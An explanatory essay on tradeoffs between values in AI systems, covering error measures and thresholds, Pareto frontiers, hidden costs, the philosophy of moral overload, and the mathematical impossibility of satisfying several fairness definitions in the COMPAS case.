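# When engineering removes conflicts between values in AI, and when it only moves them

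## What does it mean for two values to trade off in an AI system?

People usually want several things from an artificial intelligence (AI) system at once, and these aims can conflict. A hospital that buys software to predict which patients will fall ill, for example, wants it to make accurate predictions, treat different groups of patients fairly, and keep their records private. A *tradeoff* is a situation in which, among the options available, people can get more of one value only by accepting less of another. Engineers keep adding options, so a new training method may give the hospital something it could not have bought a year earlier. Inventors often announce such methods as the end of a conflict, promising, say, privacy without loss of accuracy or safety without loss of capability. Some of these announcements are right, but in other cases the two quantities described did improve while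 something that nobody reported got worse.

### Values and their measures

Nobody can measure fairness or safety as directly as height, so someone has to choose a number to stand for the value. That number, the *measure*, can miss part of the value. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this distinction between a value and its measure into computer science from the social sciences, and argued that many of the harms attributed to algorithms come from a mismatch between them. One of their examples is American software that selects patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as the measure of need. But two equally sick patients can have very different costs if one of them has less access to doctors. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although racial gaps in health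 suggest the share should have been higher. An engineer could have kept improving that model's cost predictions without making it any better at finding the patients with the greatest needs.

The same gap exists for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (*pretraining*), then train it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings to shape how it behaves (*fine-tuning*). They compare models on *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Most of the benchmark articles included a definition of what was being measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, and gave "harmlessness" as an example. A model that scores well on a harmlessness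 benchmark may therefore not be harmless by the reader's definition.

### Counting the errors of a prediction

Accuracy is also a measure, and a coarse one. Suppose the hospital's software predicts which patients will have to return within a month of going home. Of 1,000 patients, 200 return. This 20% is the *base rate*, the share of a group that actually has the property being predicted.

| | Patient returns | Patient does not return |
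|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 150 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) |
| Software does not flag the patient | 50 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) |

The software is right about 150 + 760 = 910 patients, so its accuracy is 91%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because software that never flagged anybody would score 80%. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the starker example of a model that always predicts no traffic death, which is very accurate about any given person but useless.

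More informative measures use a single row or column of the table. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the software wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the property whom it misses, 50 of 200, or 25%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the property, 150 of 190, or 79%. The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 return, the same two error rates would produce 15 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, for a positive predictive value of 23%.

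Most software of this kind gives each patient a risk score, then flags everyone above some threshold. A score is *calibrated* if the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs, so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a risk of 30% turn out to have it. Even a calibrated score doesn't determine where to put the threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose missing a patient does harm *m* and a false alarm does harm *f*. For a patient with risk *p*, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, or equivalently when *p* is above *f* / (*f* + *m*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy. If missing a patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

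Suppose that the table above used a threshold of 50%, and that lowering it to 10% leaves 20 missed patients and 160 false alarms. Accuracy drops from 91% to 82%. But if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed patient as 9, total harm also drops, from 490 to 340. A hospital that chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it.

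### The frontier

We can plot every available system as a point on a chart, with one measure on each axis. Moving from one system to another is a *Pareto improvement* (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if it makes at least one measure better and none worse, for everyone and everything counted. The *frontier* is the set of systems for which no available alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Systems on the frontier trade off against each other. If a system is behind the frontier, we don't yet have to choose between the measures, because moving to another available system would be a Pareto improvement.

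In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) drew such charts for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks and plotted accuracy against cost in dollars. On average, fewer than a third of the models lay on the frontier, and the most expensive model they ran lay on it for only one benchmark. On one set of web tasks, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

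However, a frontier depends on how its axes are measured. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of one benchmark when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but on the frontier of three when they counted tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) instead. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the costs of many of these agents from their logs, and found that one run with a published cost of $489 came to $42 under standard accounting. They also tested whether more expensive agents on the frontiers were more accurate. Of 35 steps from one agent to the next most expensive, 27 had differences in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance on the benchmark. On a set of 48 software tasks, even a 14.6-point gap between a $34 run and a $171 run could not be distinguished from chance. This doesn't prove that the agents are equally good, but it means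 some of the tradeoffs on published charts may not exist.

A frontier also does not show which point to choose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing by a ratio, such as accuracy per dollar, can favour a cheap system that falls below the lowest acceptable accuracy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that a system that has to act must settle on one point, and that this requires a weighting of the values, an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, or a human decision each time.

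### Why values conflict

Sometimes an apparent conflict between two values is just waste. The system is behind the frontier, and its owner can improve both values by switching to a better one. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But a system that looks wasteful on two measures may be better on a third. Some web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks the user's credit card number.

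In other cases the system is already on the frontier, but engineering can shift the frontier with more data, more computing power or better predictions. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error for each group of people into parts that come from an ill-suited model, too few examples, and facts about people that nobody recorded. If a model errs more often for one group because its training data includes few examples from that group, collecting more can make it both fairer and more accurate. Forcing the error rates to match without new data may require making the predictions worse for some people.

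Other conflicts are logical, meaning that the definitions themselves are incompatible and no amount of data will help. In the standard example, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a risk score cannot satisfy several attractive definitions of fairness at once when base rates differ between groups, unless it predicts perfectly.

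The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* similarly divides conflicts into "false dilemmas", "dilemmas in practice" and "true dilemmas". A company faces a false dilemma if it says it must sacrifice privacy without having studied other ways to reach its goals. Accuracy against explainability is a dilemma in practice, because the most accurate models tend to be hard to understand, but researchers are finding ways around this. These categories don't exactly match waste, engineering limits and logic, because the report's example of a true dilemma is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king, and no theorem about definitions covers her case. According to the report, a practical dilemma also leaves the option of waiting for better technology, but people go without the benefits in the meantime.

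### A gain on two axes

The hospital's current software is system A. To test its privacy, the hospital hires someone to attack the software and work out whose records were used to train it. The attack succeeds for 12% of patients. The hospital could protect the records by adding random noise during training, but reducing that figure to 4% would lower accuracy from 91% to 85%. A vendor now offers system B.

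| | Accuracy | Patients exposed by the test attack | Running cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 91% | 12% | $20,000 |
| System B | 94% | 4% | $200,000 |

B is a Pareto improvement if the two systems are compared only on accuracy and privacy, but not if running cost is included. Both systems are then on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on what else the hospital could do with $180,000 a year.

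Suppose engineers later cut B's running cost to $20,000 and nothing else gets worse. This would be a *removed tradeoff*, because an available option now satisfies both values without making anything else worse. The hospital would not have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of privacy is worth. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) makes this point in terms of decision theory, where an agent unsure how to weigh two values does not need the weights once it finds an option that is better on both.

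A more modest invention might raise system A's accuracy from 85% to 89% with exposure still at 4%. The hospital would still give up accuracy for privacy, but only two percentage points instead of six. This is an *eased tradeoff*, in which the conflict remains but people lose less of one value for each gain in the other.

Finally, suppose that the vendor sells B at its original running cost, with a brochure that prints only the first two columns. The result is a *relocated tradeoff*, in which the conflict disappears from the reported measures because the burden has moved to something unreported. If the brochure had printed the third column, the same software would have given the hospital an ordinary, open choice. Here the running cost is a *hidden parameter*, meaning a setting, definition, group, resource or assumption that still determines the choice between the values but that nobody presents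 as doing so. A small hospital with $50,000 to spend cannot run B, so its patients face the same conflict between accuracy and privacy as before.

### Where a cost can go

The downside of a tradeoff is easy to notice when it is financial, because someone eventually gets the bill. It can also shift to a threshold, a definition, a subgroup, another resource, a later stage of the work, or an assumption about attackers.

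For example, a vendor who raises the hospital's threshold can report fewer false alarms, but the change harms the patients whom the software now misses.

A conflict between values is harder to spot when it lies in how a value is defined. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that designers can soften or resolve the conflict between fairness and accuracy by mapping the routes through which a trait such as gender affects a prediction. Designers would then block only the unfair routes and keep legitimate ones, such as a disease risk that differs between the sexes. This may well work better than blocking every route. But someone has to decide which routes are unfair, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about that too.

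Accuracy can fall for some subgroups while the average hardly changes. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon, on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reveals. The usual way to train a model with it is to cap each record's influence on the model and add noise. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) explains that records from a small or hard-to-predict group would normally have influenced the model most, so the cap reduces their influence most, and the gap in accuracy between groups grows.

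Resources include data, computing power and staff time. The extra data collection that Chen and colleagues recommend costs money and can also reduce privacy, because checking whether software treats groups equally usually requires the hospital to record who belongs to which group. Cresswell notes that people want information such as age, gender and race kept private. Safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the performance lost, or the extra money or time spent, in making a system aligned (roughly, making it act as its developers intend). A benchmark that scores only performance doesn't measure the extra money or time.

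Costs that arise at a later stage are easy to leave out. The agent costs that Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated cover only the use of the model, not human review. If an agent repairs a program for a dollar, the chart shows a cost of one dollar even if an engineer then spends an afternoon checking the repair.

Assumptions about attackers matter most for privacy and security. System B's 4% figure came from one test attack, and Cresswell stresses that a failed attack does not show that a system is safe, since a stronger one might succeed. If a stronger attack could expose 12% of patients under B as well, the hospital would be paying $180,000 a year for three points of accuracy.

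## Can an invention make a moral conflict disappear?

If engineers can sometimes remove a tradeoff, perhaps they have a moral duty to try. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), three philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defend this view in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*. They point out that people who face a moral dilemma usually ask which value matters more. But the dilemma arises from the situation, so people can also try to change the situation. The argument has five steps:

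1. A person ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both.
2. Whichever she chooses, she fails to meet an obligation. Even if she chose well, something remains to regret, which philosophers call a *moral residue*.
3. The residue gives her a reason to avoid such situations. People have a *second-order duty*, meaning a duty about their other duties, to change the world so that they can do everything they ought to do.
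4. New technology can make it possible to do both A and B.
5. Engineers therefore ought to look for technology that does this, and they bring about moral progress when they succeed.

Suppose your new neighbours invite you to a party and you feel obliged to go, but you also have to look after your baby and can't find a babysitter. An ancient Greek would have had to choose, but a baby monitor lets you do both. In the paper's notation, M<sub>T</sub>(A & B) means that technology T makes it possible to do both A and B. The formula is false when T is ancient Greek technology and true when T is the baby monitor. "Possible" here means physically feasible, because no invention can make a contradiction true.

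### Moral overload

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *moral overload* for when a person cannot live by all of her values at once. In his definition, each value sets a minimum that an option must meet. The options that meet every minimum form the *moral opportunity set*, and a person is morally overloaded when this set is empty.

Suppose the hospital from the previous section requires that a system be at least 90% accurate and that a test attack expose no more than 5% of patients. System A is accurate enough but exposes too many patients, and adding enough noise to protect them would make it too inaccurate. The hospital is overloaded until someone offers it system B, which meets both requirements. If the hospital also refuses to spend more than $50,000 a year, it is overloaded again, because B costs more.

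Whether an invention ends an overload depends as much on the minimums as on the technology. Raising the private version of A to 89% accuracy doesn't end the overload, although van den Hoven and colleagues would say the overload is smaller. The same invention would be enough for a hospital that required only 88%. A tradeoff can remain even after the overload ends. If two systems meet every minimum, and one is more accurate while the other is more private, the hospital still has to choose between them, but neither choice breaks a commitment.

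Kuran listed several other ways people cope with overload. They make up for a lapse later, avoid situations that require a choice, revise their values, or talk themselves out of the conflict. Someone who wants both comfort and clean air, for example, may decide that trains are more comfortable than cars after all. Van den Hoven and colleagues add innovation to the list, because it can let people keep all their values and act on them.

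### Where the residue comes from

The idea of a residue goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called it a "remainder". In "Ethical Consistency", a 1965 essay reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, he asked whether a conflict between two obligations is more like a conflict between beliefs or between desires. If I learn that two of my beliefs cannot both be true, I have a reason to give one up. But if a thirsty man wants to stay in his comfortable chair and his drinks are across the room, discovering that he can't both stay seated and drink weakens neither desire. Whichever desire he satisfies, he may later regret not satisfying the other. If he then finds a drink within arm's reach, the conflict ends because he can do both.

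Williams argued that obligations resemble desires in this respect. His most extreme case is Agamemnon, the commander in Greek myth who kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may believe he chose the better course and still lie awake at night, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and Williams thought it would be glib to call him irrational for this.

Many philosophers had denied that both obligations could be real, since together they seem to produce a contradiction:

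1. I ought to do A.
2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.
4. From 1 and 2, I ought to do both A and B.
5. From 3, it is not the case that I ought to do both, because nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Williams responded by questioning the rule that leads to line 4, which he called the *agglomeration principle*, rather than rejecting line 1 or line 2. Other judgments don't combine in this way. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen considers it too crude to reject the rule altogether and would make its use depend on the principle that "ought" implies "can". On this view, once the baby monitor makes it possible to do both things, it follows that you ought to do both.

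Some philosophers doubt that regret shows so much. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that lost to a better one. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, asks whether there are any genuine dilemmas, meaning situations in which whatever a person does is wrong and blameworthy. If I miss lunch with a friend because I am driving an injured stranger to hospital, I owe my friend an apology, but I haven't done anything wrong.

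A weaker version of the case for innovation can survive this objection. Even if I did nothing wrong, my friend still waited alone in a restaurant, and a phone call would have spared her that. We can have a reason to want better options whenever a justified choice leaves somebody worse off. It is less clear that this reason amounts to a duty.

Williams also set a limit on what an invention can do. He discussed only conflicts that arise from the facts, and set aside the man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to hunt foxes. This man could not do everything he thinks he ought to do in any possible world, so no engineer could help him unless he changed his principles. Engineering can do almost as little to resolve the conflict between definitions of fairness in risk scores.

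### From regret to a duty

The second-order duty comes from Ruth Barcan Marcus's article "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's position with a doctor who has two patients in equal need and time to save only one. The doctor ought to save each patient. Marcus held that this doesn't make the doctor's moral code inconsistent, because there is a possible world, perhaps one with a second doctor, in which someone could obey all the code's rules. She added a second-order duty to act so that, whenever two things are each required of us, we can do both. This duty is an ideal to work towards, and it can bind people even though they will sometimes fail to meet it.

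Williams was less hopeful. He agreed that people sometimes learn from a conflict to avoid similar situations, but thought that extreme cases may offer no practical lesson. He concluded that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". So although van den Hoven and colleagues draw on both philosophers, their step from regret to a duty is much closer to Marcus.

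In their argument, the residue also both motivates people to look for a better option and explains why they have a duty to look. It is better suited to the first role. Guilt can motivate people, though it may also lead them to persuade themselves that there was never a conflict. But people who feel nothing still have the duty, so it seems to rest on the unmet obligation rather than on the feeling. This matters for organizations, where the official who makes a choice is often not the person who suffers its consequences, and where there can be good reasons to disguise how hard the choice was.

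Marcus's principle doesn't always require new technology. You can follow it by not making two promises you can't both keep. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* makes a similar point about governments, which had to choose between tracing infected people and respecting their privacy, or between slowing infections and protecting jobs. Earlier decisions, such as cuts to healthcare budgets, had often made these dilemmas more likely. An engineer who takes such a dilemma as given may build a device for a problem that a larger budget would have prevented.

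### The Dutch smart meter

Van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, describes a case in which a government had the two obligations. The Netherlands planned to put a smart meter in every home to make its electricity network more efficient and meet European targets for cutting carbon dioxide by 2020. Detailed readings would help electricity companies predict peaks in consumption and find ways to reduce them. But the meter could take a reading every seven seconds, or more than 12,000 a day, and the companies would store these in a database. Such data can reveal a lot about what people do at home, and with some effort an analyst could even use it to help work out which film a household had watched. Privacy groups campaigned against the plan, and the upper house of the Dutch parliament rejected it on data protection grounds.

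A different meter could have served many of the same purposes, because the companies need different data for different tasks. They need one total per household to send a bill, but predicting a peak takes only the combined use of many households, which they could measure with a sensor on the cable that supplies the street. The table compares the proposed meter with two simple alternatives.

| Design | What the companies receive | What they can do | What they learn about a household |
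|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed meter | A reading from each home every seven seconds | Bill customers and predict peaks | Its use of electricity throughout the day |
| Simple meter | One total from each home every two months | Bill customers | Its total use |
| Simple meter and street sensor | The same total, and the combined use of the street at every moment | Bill customers and predict the street's peaks | Its total use, if the street has enough homes |

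If the government only wanted bills and predictions, the third design would come close to removing the conflict, though someone would have to pay for the sensors, and a farmhouse alone on its cable would get little protection. The companies also couldn't charge each household more for electricity at peak times unless the meter calculated the bill inside the home. So how much of the conflict remains depends on what people want the data for.

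The Dutch government then mostly changed the rules. In 2011 parliament passed an amended law that let households refuse a smart meter, or accept one and limit how often the network company read it. Van den Hoven and colleagues would still count this as innovation, since they include new institutions as well as new devices. But the law let each household decide how much detail to share, and the network got less data from those that chose privacy, so it didn't provide both full privacy for everyone and full information for the network.

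Van den Hoven thinks the original problems would probably not have arisen if the engineers had built privacy into the system from the start. He says the same of a national system of electronic patient records, which the upper house rejected after ten years of preparation and an estimated €300 million of investment. This is plausible, although we can't know how parliament would have voted on a different design. He also acknowledges the Collingridge dilemma, which is that designers have the most freedom early in a project, when they know the least about its effects. By the time they know more, they can change less.

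### What a new option changes

An invention that works as planned may change more than the conflict it was meant to remove. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways technology changes people's moral beliefs and practices. One is by changing their *option sets*, the actions available to them. Another is by changing how much effort and money a decision takes, and how much it compromises a person's values and integrity.

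If a person's two friends are holding parties at the same time, a car can remove the conflict by letting her go to part of each. But she may now promise both friends that she will come, and she has lost her excuse for missing one. Mobile phones had a similar effect. When people had only wired telephones, they couldn't be reached once they left the house, but now they may have to explain why they didn't answer.

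Some of the new questions are much more serious. Mechanical ventilators can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped functioning, which preserves organs that would once have been lost. Doctors then had to ask whether they may keep someone on a ventilator for this purpose. Van den Hoven and colleagues note that nuclear power can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but leaves radioactive waste to future generations. They also note that prenatal tests give parents a choice about disease and abortion that earlier parents didn't have, and they wonder whether developing such tests is compatible with Marcus's principle.

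However, a new duty isn't necessarily a loss. If I have a rope when a stranger is drowning, I have a duty I wouldn't otherwise have, but the stranger is better off and I should be glad to have the rope. Most people would also accept the hard questions that ventilators raise in order to have ventilators. Van den Hoven and colleagues reply, more generally, that they claim moral progress only where an invention makes things better on every relevant value. For example, they don't count modern farming as a clear case, because it produces more grain per area of land but less per unit of energy.

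This reply protects the conclusion but makes it harder to apply because, like the definition of a Pareto improvement, it requires a list of everything that counts. Danaher and Sætra suggest, as a hypothesis, that technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the later ones. For example, drivers noticed the convenience of cars long before they understood the effect on the climate. If the hypothesis is right, a list made early will tend to make inventions look better than they are.

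The option may also be open to only some people. Danaher and Sætra note that adding options for one group can take them away from another. Their best-known example, from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is a set of bridges on Long Island that were too low for buses, so only people with cars could reach the public beaches. Historians dispute whether the planner Robert Moses intended this. An invention that helps only some people can still be progress if it leaves everyone else no worse off, but often it doesn't. Once most people carry mobile phones, for example, companies remove the public telephones that everyone else relied on.

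### Redefining the value to fit the device

An invention can also appear to satisfy a value because people have changed what they mean by that value. Van den Hoven and colleagues offer "smart" security cameras as a way of having both security and privacy, since designers can limit who sees the footage and where the data go. This may protect privacy in the sense of control over the flow of personal data, but not in the sense of being able to walk down a street without being watched. A city that declares the privacy problem solved because it uses such cameras has ignored the second sense.

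Changing a definition can be an honest response to a new technology. The ventilator created cases that older ideas of death didn't easily cover, so doctors and ethicists introduced the concept of brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses this case to argue that a technology's moral effects depend partly on the concepts people use to understand it. The new concept may well have been an improvement. But the ventilator alone didn't settle whether taking organs from these patients was permissible. People had to decide what counts as death, and those who reject the new definition still see a conflict.

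Van den Hoven and colleagues think that technology rarely changes our most fundamental values, so we can usually judge an invention by the values we already have. They also quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that revising a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes the code less demanding. Both points suggest that designers should write down what a value requires before they build the device, and then ask the people who raised the concern whether the finished design resolves it. In the Dutch case, that would have meant asking the privacy groups.

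### Losing the practice of choosing

A different worry is that people lose something when moral life becomes easier. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, Frank (2019) imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where technology helps everyone behave well with little effort. Shops put sustainable food at eye level, a drug helps people care about distant disaster victims, and street lighting calms aggressive crowds. Frank calls this *moral offloading*, by analogy with letting a phone remember your appointments. People who never have to struggle with a moral question might become complacent, doubt themselves less, and stop noticing new kinds of harm.

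Frank considers this worry and rejects it, at least as a claim that moral progress depends on struggle. The research she cites on nurses shows that struggle can do both good and harm. Nurses suffer *moral distress* when they know what they ought to do but an institution prevents them from doing it. This distress sometimes leads them to report bad practice, but it can also make them numb to ethical problems or make them think about quitting. It would also be strange to withhold a useful invention so that people could practise making painful choices. For example, nobody would create a shortage of ventilators to give doctors more experience of deciding who gets one.

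The worry is stronger for some technologies than for others. A baby monitor changes what a parent can do without affecting her judgment. Frank's shop shelves change what a shopper does without her having to think about it, and a machine that made the choice for her would go further. People sometimes value making the choice themselves. A patient may want to decide about her own treatment even if a machine would have picked the same one. Van den Hoven and colleagues could answer that deciding for oneself is another relevant value, so a machine that takes the decision away from her doesn't improve matters on every relevant value.

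Lost skill is harder to handle this way, because it may not matter until something goes wrong. Frank assumes for the sake of argument that the technologies get morality right, but real designers make mistakes, and someone has to notice them. Doctors who have spent years following a program's advice about which patients need extra care may be slower to see that it is missing the sickest ones.

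## Why can a risk score not satisfy every definition of fairness at once?

A baby monitor can end a conflict between attending a party and looking after a baby because the two obligations clash only in practice. A new device can do much less about some conflicts over fairness, which lie in the definitions themselves. The best-known example began as a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce a score from 1 to 10, which its maker, Northpointe, labels as low risk (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

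### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists had obtained the county's scores through a public records request and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag. The table gives the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and the measures calculated from them.

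| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The score's errors favoured white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

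Northpointe replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, supported the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which compared the groups within each risk category. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. The criminologists also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high categories. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

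Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same false flags, 805 for Black defendants and 349 for white defendants, by different totals. As a share of all flagged defendants of each race, these are 37% and 41%, so a judge who wants to know how often flags are wrong would get a similar answer for both races. As a share of defendants with no new arrest, they are 45% and 23%. This large difference matters to a defendant who has no intention of committing a crime, because he wants to know how likely the program is to flag him anyway.

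### Three conditions and a theorem

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg first hoped to find a score that would satisfy both sides. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Four groups of researchers worked on the problem separately in 2016, and all of them concluded that nobody could. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan stated the problem in terms of three conditions:

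- **Calibration within groups.** The score is calibrated in each group separately, so a given score means the same risk in both.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition has an obvious appeal. Without calibration, a score of 30% could mean a real risk of 20% in one group and 40% in the other, and a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race. If the score lacks balance for the negative class, people who will not reoffend get higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

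*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof needs little more than school algebra. It starts with a group with base rate *p*, where *x* is the average score of people without the property and *y* is the average score of people with it.

1. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*. For example, if ten people each have a score of 30%, their scores add up to 3, and three of them have the property. Adding up all the scores in the group therefore gives the number of people with the property.
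2. The average score of the group is also (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).
3. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups.
4. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%. Then *x* must equal 1 − *y* because of one group, and a quarter of 1 − *y* because of the other. This is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so everyone with the property has a score of 100% and everyone without it has a score of 0%.

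Any other pair of unequal base rates leads to the same result. If the base rates are equal, the two groups give the same equation, and the conflict goes away. A score could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate, though it would not tell people apart.

The equation also applies when prediction is imperfect. Suppose a calibrated score gives people with the property an average score of 60% in both groups. People without it must then average 40% in the group with the higher base rate and 10% in the other.

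None of these steps depends on whether the scores come from a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge's experience. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, explains that the impossibility is mathematical rather than computational, so a faster computer can help only if it leads to better predictions. If a county scrapped COMPAS and let judges estimate risk by themselves, their estimates would have the same conflict, but it would be harder to notice because judges don't usually write down a probability for each defendant. A score can't even come very close to meeting all three conditions unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

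The theorem doesn't settle whether fairness requires all three of the measures it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Green and Hu's objection that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their warning about the theorem's moral meaning is reasonable, but a risk score still cannot satisfy all three measures at once.

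### How base rates determine the errors

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves a similar result for programs that either flag a person or don't. This version is especially useful because it gives the size of the disparity. In what follows, a group has *N* people and base rate *p*, and FPR, FNR and PPV stand for its false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value.

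1. The group contains *pN* people with the property. The program flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. With a PPV of 0.75, for example, there is one false flag for every three correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the property gives the false positive rate:

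FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the *odds* of having the property, which are 1 for a base rate of 50% and 1/4 for a base rate of 20%. If two groups have different odds but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or the program flags nobody who has the property.

The formula holds for any set of counts. For the Black defendants in Broward County it gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for the white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23, which match ProPublica's figures. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. The difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, which raised the ratio, while the slightly higher PPV of their flags lowered it. So the theorem explains why there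 had to be some disparity, but a different program or threshold could have produced a smaller one.

Northpointe could also have kept the PPV equal for both groups and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white one. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. In another of her calculations, which ProPublica later described, she changed how COMPAS scores translate into flags until the program was wrong equally often about both groups. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a flag no longer meant a similar chance of a new arrest for both groups.

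People disagree about which of these outcomes is fairest. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that, unless error rates are equal, one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the program. Flores and colleagues see the difference in base rates as a fact about defendants and the justice system, rather than a bias in the test.

### When better prediction helps

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A court replaces its program with a much better one. Each program has the same PPV and FNR for both groups.

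| Program | Group | Correct flags | False flags | People without the property | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (PPV 0.7, FNR 0.3) | A | 350 | 150 | 500 | 30% |
| Old (PPV 0.7, FNR 0.3) | B | 140 | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |
| New (PPV 0.95, FNR 0.05) | A | 475 | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| New (PPV 0.95, FNR 0.05) | B | 190 | 10 | 800 | 1.25% |

The gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to 3.75, but their ratio stays at 4 to 1. When we divide one rate by the other, the terms for PPV and FNR cancel, leaving only the ratio of the base-rate odds, which is 1 divided by 1/4. Better prediction can't change this ratio as long as the program still makes some false flags and works equally well for both groups. It therefore eases the tradeoff if we measure unfairness by the gap, but not if we measure it by the ratio.

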